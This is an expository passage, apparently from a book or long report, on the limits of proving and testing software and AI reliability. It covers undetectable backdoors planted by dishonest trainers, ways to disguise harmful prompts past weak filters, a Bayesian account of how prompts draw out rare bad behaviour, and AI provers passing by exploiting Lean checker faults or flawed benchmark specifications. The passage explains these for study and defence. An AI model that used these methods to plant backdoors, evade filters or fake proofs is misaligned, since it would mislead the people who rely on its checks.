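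For ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million photographs, Bubeck and Sellke estimated that a robust model would need 10 to 100 billion weights. Networks trained for robustness at the time had 100 million to one billion. They called this discussion "highly speculative" because it depends on a guess about how many dimensions the photographs really occupy.

The law is also less universal than its title suggests, because the proof assumes isoperimetry, meaning that every smooth function is nearly constant over most of the data. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) found that without this assumption about n weights may be enough, instead of nd. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant for bounded data in general is of the order of n^(1/d). For 14 million images of 150,528 numbers each, n^(1/d) is about 1.0001, so the general bound barely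 constrains the Lipschitz constant.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

So far we have assumed that the maker of the model is honest. Suppose a bank pays a contractor to train a model that approves or refuses loans. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that the contractor can keep a secret key for turning any refusal into an approval with a tiny change to the application, such as to the last digits of the amount, and that the bank's tests would not reveal the backdoor.

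The proven results depend on what the bank can see. If the bank can only submit applications and see the answers, the contractor can plant such a backdoor in any model, and finding a single input that exposes it is as hard as forging a digital signature. If the bank has all the weights and the training data, the proof covers only two simple kinds of model, one of them a network with a single hidden layer. There the contractor follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. To detect this, the bank would have to solve problems that cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve.

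Undetectable backdoors also make it harder for honest makers to show that their models are robust. If a training method always produces perfectly robust models, but somebody can plant an undetectable backdoor in it, the backdoored model will have an adversarial example for every input, and no efficient test can tell it from the robust one. With such a method, inspecting the finished model cannot certify that it is robust. The bank could instead supply the random numbers itself and demand a proof that the contractor used them. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that this works when the bank is only renting computers, but less easily when it is paying for expertise.

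An attacker who can only add bad examples to the training data is in a weaker position. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who influence training only through the labels on those examples. Training can install such an attacker's secret rule only by learning it from labelled examples, so a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it by the same procedure. A rule that is too hard to learn cannot be installed this way. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, attacker and defender both succeeded when the rule was easy to learn, and both did no better than chance when it was hard. However, the defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and Kaneko leaves open how to get them.

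It may also be possible to remove a backdoor without finding it, much as washing your hands removes germs that you cannot see. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, illustrate the idea with a program that should add numbers modulo n, as a clock adds hours, but gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To add x and y safely:

1. Pick a random number u.
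2. Have the program compute x + u and y − u.
3. Have it add the two results. The u cancels, which leaves x + y.
4. Repeat with fresh values of u and take the most common answer.

Even if the program is always wrong about x + y, its three calculations are all correct together at least 55% of the time, so repeating them makes an error very unlikely. If the program has no fault, the procedure doesn't introduce any errors.

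The trick works because the right answer to one sum follows from the right answers to other, random sums. Goldwasser and colleagues proved similar results for data in which the true answers lie close to a linear or polynomial formula, or to certain simple functions such as shallow decision trees. Their assumptions are about the world, so a dishonest contractor cannot undermine them. But nobody has shown that loan defaults or stop signs have this structure.

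### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Developers often put a filter in front of a language model to block harmful prompts. The filter is usually much smaller than the model, since it has to run on every request. Ball and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that an attacker can exploit this difference in computing power. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are some language models for which an attacker can disguise a harmful request so that the model can recover its meaning but no efficient filter can tell it from a harmless one. Filtering the model's answers has a similar limit in some settings. They conclude that a developer cannot put intelligence in one component and judgment in another.

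The theorem does not rule out protection by a filter with as much computing power as the model, or by judgment inside the model itself. A weak filter could also refuse everything it cannot interpret, though it would then block some harmless requests. The proof establishes only that vulnerable models exist, so it does not show that a given product is vulnerable.

### Rare behaviour and false statements in language models

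Training a model to refuse makes bad behaviour rare. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked whether rare is good enough when an attacker writes the prompt. They treated the model as a mixture of two sources of text, a badly behaved one with a small share α and a well-behaved one with the rest. A prompt works as evidence about which source is writing. If each sentence of the prompt is e^β times as likely to come from the bad source, then by Bayes's rule k sentences change the odds of bad behaviour from α/(1 − α) to

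α/(1 − α) · e^(βk)

In this simplified version, the odds become even when k = ln((1 − α)/α) / β. With β = 1 and a share α of one in a million, the attacker needs 14 sentences. If further training cuts the share to one in a trillion, he needs 28, and only a share of exactly zero removes the danger.

The theorem assumes that the two sources remain distinguishable sentence after sentence, and that the model keeps shifting towards the bad one as the evidence builds up. A real model might not satisfy these assumptions. The attacker also has to find the right sentences and have enough room for them in the prompt. The theorem does not cover a system that ends the conversation after the third suspicious message.

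Models also produce false statements when nobody is attacking them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explained part of this by comparing writing an answer with judging one. Let V be the set of acceptable answers and E the set of wrong ones. Someone shows you an answer that is equally likely to be a genuine one from the data or a random wrong one, and you must decide which. Any language model can serve as a judge in this game if you accept exactly those answers to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of wrong answers. If the judge is wrong at rate err_iiv (for "is it valid"), the model's own rate of wrong answers satisfies

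err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The proof counts the judge's two kinds of mistake. Every wrong answer the judge accepts has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model must produce such answers fairly often. Every acceptable answer the judge rejects has a low probability, so the missing probability must have gone to wrong answers, unless the model's probabilities differ greatly from those in the data. The term δ measures this mismatch. Ordinary training on text tends to keep δ small, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the probabilities would reduce the loss.

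A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two acceptable answers, the right date and "I don't know". If the judge is wrong 10% of the time, the model gives a wrong date at least 19% of the time, less δ. Kalai and colleagues showed that for facts that follow no pattern, the error rate should be at least about the share of those facts that appear only once in the training data.

A program can easily avoid saying anything false by looking up answers in a fixed list of correct ones and otherwise replying "I don't know". Such a program has a large δ, since it does not imitate its training text. Kalai and colleagues argue that later training does not push models further toward saying "I don't know" because most tests give that reply no more credit than a wrong answer. They suggest announcing a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. At t = 0.75 an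 error loses three points, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above 75%.

Shafahi and colleagues considered the same workaround for image classifiers, but noted that an attacker can push inputs into the "don't know" category. If a car hands control to the driver whenever it is unsure, an attacker could make it do so at every junction.

### Arguments from Gödel and Turing

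Several recent papers make a much stronger claim, that logic itself rules out secure AI. One way to test such an argument is to apply it to a pocket calculator or a human guard. If it applies equally to them, it is not evidence of a weakness specific to learned models.

Vassilev (2025), who co-wrote the NIST catalogue, argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that some forbidden prompts will get past any set of guardrails. The proof relies on a version of Gödel's theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. In it, no checker can establish the truth that every program that outputs a certain prompt is longer than n. That truth concerns how far the prompt can be compressed, not whether it is harmful. For example, infinitely many prompts contain the letter q, and the proof applies equally to a policy that forbids them, yet a one-line filter blocks them all.

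Vassilev's version for prompts of limited length is also flawed. In one of its two cases the supposed truth is false, and Vassilev counts the checker's failure to verify it as a success for the theorem. He extends his results to every system that computes, and he compares the limits to those of humans, so by his own account they are not specific to learned models. His informal point is better. A finite list of rules has trouble with the endless ways people can phrase a request, although this is also true for a human guard with a rulebook.

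*A Non-Formulable Theorem* (Buono, 2026), a draft by an independent researcher, claims that no sufficiently expressive finite system of rules can derive a certain statement about its own limits. It explicitly applies this claim to legal systems, economic models and formal verifiers as well as AI. A spam filter can stop spam without deriving statements about itself. The draft also treats derivability as decidable, on the grounds that one can list all possible derivations. Listing them will eventually confirm any derivable statement, but if a statement is not derivable, the search may never end, as in the halting problem.

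*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) offers five impossibility proofs. One is that safe models have "measure zero", meaning that they take up no volume in the space of possible models. The same is true of models that add correctly. A model that computes a·x + b·y adds correctly only when a = b = 1, which is a single point in the plane of possible weights, but two well-chosen examples are enough to find it. Another proof concerns how much computation it takes to check that a model is safe on every input. It is a worst-case result, like those for ordinary programs, and the same difficulty arises in checking circuits of plain logic gates.

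Yao also argues that people use machine learning because they cannot list all the rules, but that the examples needed to make it safe would require the full list. But human guards learn from examples without a full list, and people don't consider that a contradiction. In the two-sphere problem, Gilmer and colleagues trained a second network whose form suited the task, and it learned a boundary with no errors anywhere. When trained on only a million examples, the same network made no mistakes on 20 million test points, but 325 of its 500 learned coefficients were outside the range that perfect accuracy requires. So learning from examples can succeed completely, though a test score may not show whether it has.

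Yao's point about rare disasters comes closest to being specific to learning, because a model that learns only from examples will see very few of them. But developers can add a written rule, such as a hard limit on a payment, before a disaster happens.

### Existence, cost and assumptions

The sounder theorems differ in what they establish, and a deployed system may fail to meet the conditions of any of them.

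| Result | What it establishes | Condition that may not hold |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric theorems | Existence: a small harmful change lies near most inputs | The data are spread out |
| Bubeck and Sellke | Cost: smooth fitting needs many weights | Isoperimetry, and training that fits the noise |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, on planting backdoors | Cost: no efficient test detects the backdoor | A dishonest trainer and, if the tester sees the weights, a simple kind of model |
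| Ball and colleagues | Cost: no efficient filter blocks the disguised request | A filter weaker than the model, and a model that can undo the disguise |
| Wolf and colleagues | Existence: some prompt brings out the rare behaviour | The model keeps shifting as the prompt grows |
| Kalai and colleagues | Existence: a minimum rate of false answers | Probabilities that match the training data |

An existence theorem gives no estimate of how long an attacker must search, and Shafahi and colleagues list the difficulty of that search among the things that could protect a system in practice. In the results about computational difficulty, however, the defender faces the hard computation. The ones on backdoors and filters also depend on cryptographic assumptions, but a bank has little reason to hope these are false, because its encrypted payments depend on similar ones.

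## Formal verification in practice, for programs and for neural networks

Despite the limits on checking programs in general, a few teams have proved that software others rely on is correct. Their programs are the best counterexamples to the claim that software always has flaws.

Here is the cash machine's withdrawal rule as a theorem in Lean, a programming language that is also a proof assistant, a tool for writing and checking proofs:

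```
theorem withdrawal (balance amount : Int)
    (h1 : 0 < amount) (h2 : amount ≤ balance) :
    0 ≤ balance - amount ∧ balance - amount < balance := by omega
```

The second line gives the assumptions, and the third gives the conclusion that the new balance is at least zero and less than the old one. `omega` is an automatic method for simple arithmetic that builds a proof and passes it to a proof checker. The checker tests every step against the rules of logic, so it does not matter how `omega` found the proof.

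`Int` stands for the whole numbers of mathematics, which have no upper limit. A bank's computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, and a sum that grows too large can wrap round to a negative one. A proof about real software therefore needs a model of the machine as well. The work usually goes like this:

1. Engineers write the specification in the language of logic.
2. They write or borrow a model of what each instruction does to the computer's memory.
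3. They prove that the specification allows everything the program can do in the model. For a large program they often go through intermediate descriptions, each closer to the code than the last.
4. The proof checker goes through the whole argument.

As in the card fraud, the specification may still be wrong, and so may the model.

### seL4 and the Spectre attacks

The kernel of an operating system has complete control of the machine and stops other programs from reading or overwriting one another's memory. The developers of seL4, a very small kernel, finished their first proof in 2009. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the proof covered 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C. It took 200,000 lines of proof, or about 27 for each line of C covered. By comparison, the Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of code.

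The 2009 theorem is that seL4's C code does what its specification describes and nothing else, which rules out crashes and buffer overflows (writing past the end of a block of memory). For some versions of the kernel, later proofs extend this to the machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. Other proofs show that programs running on seL4 cannot change one another's data, block one another's access to resources or obtain one another's secrets without permission.

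seL4's developers report that nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use. They have an interest in saying so, but they also report defects in the parts of the same kernel that the proofs leave out, such as the start-up code and the multicore version. Since one project produced both, careful programming alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

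seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what could still go wrong. The proofs assume that the hardware works, that about 340 lines of assembly code are right, and that no device, such as a network card, overwrites the kernel's memory. The confidentiality proof also assumes that its model of the hardware includes every channel through which information can travel. The developers state plainly that this last assumption is false.

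The Spectre attacks, made public in January 2018, exploited a channel of this kind. Processors save time by guessing which way a program will branch and starting the work in advance. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the data it fetched leaves traces in the cache, a small, fast memory. An attacker's program can fill the cache with its own data, let the victim program run, and then time its own reads. A slow read shows that the victim displaced the attacker's data from that part of the cache. In a Spectre attack, the attacker gets the processor to make wrong guesses while running the victim program, and the traces they leave depend on a secret.

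The theorem about seL4 is still true, because it covers only channels in the model, and the model contains no cache timings. As *Time Protection* (2018) notes, the distinction between timing channels and storage channels goes back to the 1970s, and seL4's developers excluded fine-grained timing when they published the confidentiality proof in 2013. Böhme is therefore only partly right to use the case as an example of a requirement that nobody had thought of, although it was a surprise how much an attacker could extract through timing.

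The repair, called time protection, has taken years. It divides the shared caches between programs, wipes the parts it cannot divide, and makes every switch between programs take a fixed time. Its designers have built and tested it, but the proof is unfinished. Sison (2026), in *Where are we with Time Protection?*, explained why the original plan failed. The team added to the specification a record of the memory addresses that the kernel touches. This broke many existing proofs, which had assumed that nothing changed at points where the record now did, and more than 685 breakages remained after the team had fixed the first ones. Better proofs may not be enough, since researchers found in 2020 that common processors had hidden state that no operating system could clear.

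### Random tests of a verified compiler

A compiler can introduce errors into a correct program by translating it wrongly. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) built Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If one compiler disagreed with the others, it was probably wrong. The hard part was generating programs that avoid the 191 situations in which the C standard leaves a program's meaning undefined, because a disagreement in those cases isn't evidence of a bug.

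Over three years, researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown faults to the makers of 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. The commercial compilers, some of which are routinely used for safety-critical equipment, did both within a few hours of testing.

One of the 11 was CompCert, which comes with a machine-checked proof that the translated program behaves like the original. It mistranslated this function:

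```
int bar (unsigned x) {
    return -1 <= (1 && x);
}
```

The expression in brackets is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is always true and the function should return 1, but CompCert's translation returned 0. The proof did not cover the front end, the part that reads the source code, where this fault and five others like it occurred. Yang and colleagues also found a gap in CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. The model set no limit on the size of a number inside one kind of instruction, so CompCert produced invalid instructions, which the next tool in the chain rejected.

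In six years of processor time, tests with Csmith found no faults in the verified middle of CompCert, the part that rearranges programs to make them faster. All the other compilers tested had faults in that part. Csmith did not generate floating-point arithmetic, strings or recursion, so the tests covered only part of the C language. CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to part of the front end.

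### Faults around verified systems

Banks and websites keep copies of their data on several computers, and it is hard to keep the copies consistent when machines crash and messages get lost. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems with machine-checked proofs that they do this correctly. In more than eight months they found no faults in the protocols, although mature systems without proofs have many such faults. They found 16 faults elsewhere, of which 11 were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, three were in the verification tools, and two were in specifications.

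In Chapar, the proved algorithm assumed a reliable network, but the connecting code sent messages by UDP, which can lose or repeat them. A repeated message could restore an old value, and a lost one could leave a server permanently out of date. In Verdi, a client could hide a second command after a line break inside a request, which made the server answer later requests incorrectly. IronFleet's specification did not require the server to carry out each request exactly once, so the proof would also have held for a server that acted twice on a duplicated request. Two of the faults in the verification tools could make them approve incorrect programs.

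Three prototypes are a small sample, but all 16 faults were in interface code, specifications and tools. These parts typically amount to a few hundred lines, so testers can focus on them. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that detects 13 of the faults.

### Proofs written by AI

Few companies verify their software, mainly because proofs take so much work. The CompCert compiler took about three person-years, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), and Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) puts its proofs at eight times the length of the compiler. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects language models to change this. The models often produce nonsense, but the proof checker rejects invalid proofs and the model can try again.

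AI agents can now do part of the work of formal verification. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes an AI coding agent that completed many complex proof steps alone but needed an expert as its "project manager". Category's *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* concerns a payment system in which every accepted transaction must be able to cover its fees. Proving this for a model of the system took four person-weeks in July 2025. The company estimates that it would take less than one with current agents, though this is a guess about its own work. Leo Yao's *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) still describes verified code as too expensive for most production use.

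Working autonomously, ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a Lean version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved it correct. Lean (2026) presents one of the main theorems, that compressing any data and then decompressing it returns the original. A compressor and decompressor that both left the data unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, but the agents also proved results about the compression format, and the program passed zlib's test suite.

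In April 2026 a programmer set another AI agent to attack lean-zip, after removing the theorems and documentation so that it would not know about the proofs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports the result of 105 million test runs. The agent found no memory faults in the verified code, but it found two faults outside it:

- The part that reads ZIP files, for which nobody had proved anything, trusted the size stated in the file. A 156-byte file could claim to hold several exabytes, and the program would run out of memory and crash.
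- Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses, added 24 to the requested size before reserving memory. If the size was close to 2⁶⁴, the sum wrapped round to about 23, and the program then tried to read a huge amount of data into a space of 23 bytes. The fault affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time.

Lean's proof checker has had faults. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, and Lean accepted it. The developers say they pushed a fix an hour after receiving a full report, in an account quoted in skybrian's forum post *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. According to Lean's release notes, the fault let a malicious program prove any theorem, even under the recommended procedure for checking untrusted proofs. A second, independently written checker did not have this fault,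 but Kumar got past it by using a different fault. Six days earlier, the developers had fixed another fault in Lean's checker, which Patrick Hulin discovered with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol.

In September Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a mismatch between Lean's logic and its compiled code, outside the proof checker. If a program requested one byte at an extremely distant position in a text, the logic defined the result as empty, but the compiled code returned the whole text. A proof could use both results to derive a contradiction, and from that any statement. This worked only with an option that relies on the compiler being correct, and Lean lists that option among a proof's assumptions, which anyone can inspect.

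An honest engineer would be unlikely to stumble on most of these faults, but an AI system that keeps trying until the tool reports success is more likely to find them. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) found that at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a theorem-proving model, depended on an earlier fault that made Lean report success when no theorem had been checked.

Specifications are harder to repair than checkers. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) cites a company's claim to have solved 96.8% of a code-verification benchmark. Such scores depend on the benchmark's specifications, and *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) lists 80 faulty ones in a benchmark of this kind. In several, missing brackets changed the meaning. A program that always returned −1 would satisfy one of them, and every program would satisfy another. A model could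 earn full marks on these by validly proving that a useless program meets the specification. If AI makes proofs easy to produce, people will spend more of their time reading specifications.

### What one can prove about a neural network

For the road-sign reader, researchers can try to prove only the partial requirement about small changes, one photograph at a time. Each proof must cover every change smaller than a chosen distance ε.

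In many networks, each unit adds up its inputs, multiplied by weights, and replaces the total with zero if it is negative. Take a network with a single input x between −1 and 1 and two units, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), whose sum is the output. Suppose we want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each unit lies between 0 and 1, so the quickest calculation shows only that the sum is at most 2. We can prove the tighter limit by splitting the problem into two cases. If x is zero or positive, the second unit is zero and the output is at most 1. If x is negative, the first unit is zero and the output is again at most 1.

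Verification is difficult because a network with 300 units can have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that the problem is NP-complete, so a method that was fast on every network would also yield fast methods for many other problems for which nobody has found one. They built a solver that splits cases only when necessary, and tested it on 300-unit networks from a prototype system for avoiding collisions between aircraft. One requirement was that a network must never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. The solver proved that nearly all the networks met this requirement, and it found counterexamples to some other requirements.

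Those networks have five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, so engineers can use them to define "directly ahead". Engineers cannot define the contents of a photograph in this way, and a proof about one photograph does not apply to others. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that a network classifies correctly and for which they can prove that no small change to the picture alters the answer.

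Training a network so that a solver can prove things about it makes it less accurate on unaltered pictures. Ordinary networks score over 95% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. In *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2024) trained a network to withstand changes of up to 2 steps out of 255 in each colour value. It classified about 80% of unaltered pictures correctly, and its certified accuracy, the share it provably classifies correctly under any such change, was about 63%. For changes of up to 8 steps, the figures were about 53% and 35%.

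Solvers have improved a lot since 2017. At VNN-COMP, an annual competition, they get a network, a requirement and a time limit, and must return a proof or a counterexample. A solver called α,β-CROWN won every year from 2021 to 2025. The competition's benchmarks have ranged from the aircraft networks, with about 13,000 weights each, to an image classifier with 138 million. In some of the questions about the classifier, only a few pixels can change, so a network's size is a poor guide to what a solver can prove about it.

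Verification of neural networks can also fail because the mathematical model differs from the real machine. Many solvers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but the computer running the network rounds its results. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used this rounding to construct adversarial images for networks that a solver had certified as robust.

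### Certified robustness by adding noise

Jeremy Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoided looking inside the network. Their method makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the network gives the winning answer on a share p of all possible noisy copies, where p is above one half, then no change shorter than

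R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal number stays below with probability p.

The proof uses the same geometry as the theorems about errors lying close to most inputs, this time for the defender.

1. An attacker who moves the picture by a distance r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it.
2. The worst case for the defender is a flat boundary at right angles to the move, with the winning answer on the near side.
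3. In that case the winning share falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal number is below z.
4. This stays above one half as long as r is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p), so the answer stays the same.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.84, the guaranteed distance is about 0.5. Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies and accepted a 0.1% chance that a given certificate is wrong. Even if every copy gave the same answer, they could only conclude that p was at least 0.99993, which limits the guaranteed distance to about 3.8σ. More noise increases this distance but makes the pictures harder to recognise.

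The method works on networks too large for exact solvers. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test pictures against changes of length 0.5, with colour values between 0 and 1. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, raised this to 71% by cleaning the noisy copies with a second model before classifying them.

A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over a picture of 150,528 numbers, alters each number by only about a third of a step on a scale of 0 to 255. Changing just 50 pixels by half their range gives a length of about 6. The stop-sign markings that NIST describes would probably be far outside the guarantee, as would snow or a bent sign.

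### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed using proofs to address harm directly. In their scheme, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may bound the probability of harm instead of ruling it out. They argue that tests alone cannot justify confidence in very capable systems.

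The specification gap is much wider here than it was for the bank. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that nobody has models of the world good enough to support such proofs, and that AI is unlikely to supply them soon. To prove that an AI-designed molecule will harm nobody, a verifier would need an accurate model of the human body and detailed facts about the people exposed to it. "Harm" also has no agreed mathematical definition. seL4's developers left out cache timing, even though they were working with a machine that people had designed and documented. A world model would have to cover far more.

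Supporters reply that many useful requirements are narrow. For example, engineers could require that a controller keep a reactor's temperature below a limit, and a model of the reactor that overstates how fast the temperature rises would be good enough for the proof. The aircraft networks show that such proofs are possible for a learned model if it is small and its inputs have clear meanings. For larger models, engineers can prove properties of ordinary code that limits what the model can do. They can also have the model write a program and a proof about that program, as with lean-zip, so they don't need to prove anything about the model itself.

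This is a good reply for reactors and compression libraries, but it does not apply to a general-purpose assistant that reads email and acts on it, because nobody has written a specification for most of the harms such an assistant could cause. For example, an engineer can prove that the assistant never sends a payment above £100, but not that it pays the right person.

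## How much reliability testing can demonstrate

When nobody can prove a system correct, its makers can still run it many times and count the failures. This supports only the third of the bank's claims, that the system's failure rate is below a stated number. The lowest rate they can demonstrate depends on how many runs they can do.

Suppose a program fails on each trial with probability p, and the outcome of one trial has no effect on the next. Testers run n trials and see no failures.

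1. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is almost exactly e^(−np).
2. If p is so large that this chance is below 5%, a clean record would be a surprising piece of luck, and the testers can reject that value of p with 95% confidence.
3. The chance equals 5% when np = −ln 0.05, which is 2.996, or about 3.
4. The testers can therefore claim with 95% confidence that p is below 3/n.

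Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the same multipliers for hours of continuous operation instead of separate trials.

Under this rule, testing can show that a system meets a modest reliability goal. A bank that wants to show fewer than one error in ten million withdrawals needs 30 million withdrawals without an error, which a large bank can collect in ordinary business. But some industries require far greater reliability. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites requirements of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours for airliners and one in a trillion hours for a processor on urban trains.

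| Highest acceptable failure rate | Failure-free record needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 demands | 30,000 demands |
| 1 in 10 million withdrawals | 30 million withdrawals |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years |
| 1 in a trillion hours | 3 trillion hours, or about 342 million years |

The airliner figure is not excessively strict. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a system only just met it, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure from that system, and each aircraft has many such systems.

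Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a slightly stricter requirement, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets it fails on average once in ten billion hours, or about 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for a failure to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli add that such systems are too expensive to test more than about ten copies, which makes the realistic wait 114,000 years.

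### Finding and fixing faults

Testers normally fix the faults they find, so the program improves during testing. Engineers have models that extrapolate this improvement, so perhaps a few months of testing could justify a prediction about the finished program's reliability.

Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment on six programs. One of them, A1, failed on 98% of inputs with one fault removed and on 0.08% with six removed. The logarithm of the failure rate fell roughly in a straight line as faults were removed. A flight control system that handles ten inputs a second must fail on fewer than about 3 in 10¹⁵ of them to meet the requirement. If A1 followed the same line, reaching that rate would mean removing 23 faults, and the 23rd would cause failures so rarely that testers would need about 340,000 years to find it. For the other five programs, finding the last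 fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These estimates assume that the line stays straight far beyond the data.

Testing finds the frequent faults first. Littlewood and Strigini show this in the test record of a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total running time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Each improvement therefore took proportionally longer than the one before. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule this out except to run the repaired program for a long time without failure.

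### What other evidence can add

Engineers rarely rely on tests alone. They also know who built the system, by what method, and whether earlier products worked. Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics to ask how much this knowledge can add to test results. Bayesian statistics treats probability as a degree of belief and updates it as evidence comes in.

Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for t hours without failure should give it an even chance of running for another t hours without failure. Showing an even chance of a billion hours therefore requires a billion hours of testing. Only very strong prior knowledge can shorten this. Testers who want to show an even chance of a million hours by testing for only a thousand must practically believe the program has that chance before they begin.

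A good track record does not justify such a belief. If a company's method has produced n successful systems out of n, and nothing else is known about the method, the probability that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in a row, the next system still has a one in twelve chance of failing. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that the new system resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of how similar two programs are. Combining a good track record with a long test helps somewhat, but Littlewood and Strigini conclude that the gap is still several orders of magnitude.

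Software may be extremely reliable even if testing cannot demonstrate it in advance. The Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a requirement of at most three minutes of downtime a year, until a large outage in January 1990. But engineers learned how reliable the switches were by using many of them for years, and an aircraft designer needs to know before the first passengers board.

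*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* returned to the subject in 2011. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests practical, but confidence in the results now depended on whether the simulator was realistic and whether the program that marked the answers was right. The paper also rejected the common belief that the earlier work had proposed a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence its makers can collect.

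By then they put more weight on a different kind of claim, the probability that a program has no faults at all. If engineers had good reason to be 99% sure that a flight control program was faultless, the chance that it ever caused a failure would be at most 1%, however long the fleet flew, compared with 10% in the earlier fleet calculation. Machine-checked proofs like seL4's are evidence for such a claim, but counting failures helps little. The hard part is justifying the 99%. Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

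### Slow systems and small input spaces

Testing can demonstrate very low failure rates for systems that seldom have to act. An emergency shutdown system may face a real demand once a year, and testers can simulate thousands of demands in a day. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to their one-in-a-billion requirement takes about 1.3 years instead of 1.14 million. At one input a month, 16 days would be enough. They warn that slow systems usually take longer to process each input, and that somebody also has to check every answer.

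A small input space is better still, because testers can try every input and need no statistics. If the withdrawal check used 16-bit numbers for the balance and the amount, a computer could try every pair in a few seconds. The result would be as good as a proof, provided that the program's answer depends only on those two numbers. Testers could not try every input to a road-sign reader that takes 150,528 numbers.

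### Three programs and a vote

Aircraft designers get reliable hardware from less reliable parts by installing several and using the output that most of them agree on. The bank could do the same with software by paying three companies to write the withdrawal program separately from one specification, running all three versions, and using the majority result. This is called N-version programming.

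If each of the three versions fails independently on a fraction p of inputs, at least two of them fail on the same input about 3p² of the time. If p is one in a million, that is three in a trillion. Each version would need only moderate testing, because the much lower combined rate could be calculated by multiplying the individual rates. In Butler and Finelli's example of a program that runs once a second, the chance of failure in an hour is about one in 100 million. Without assuming independence, they can say only that the chance is between zero and about one in 100.

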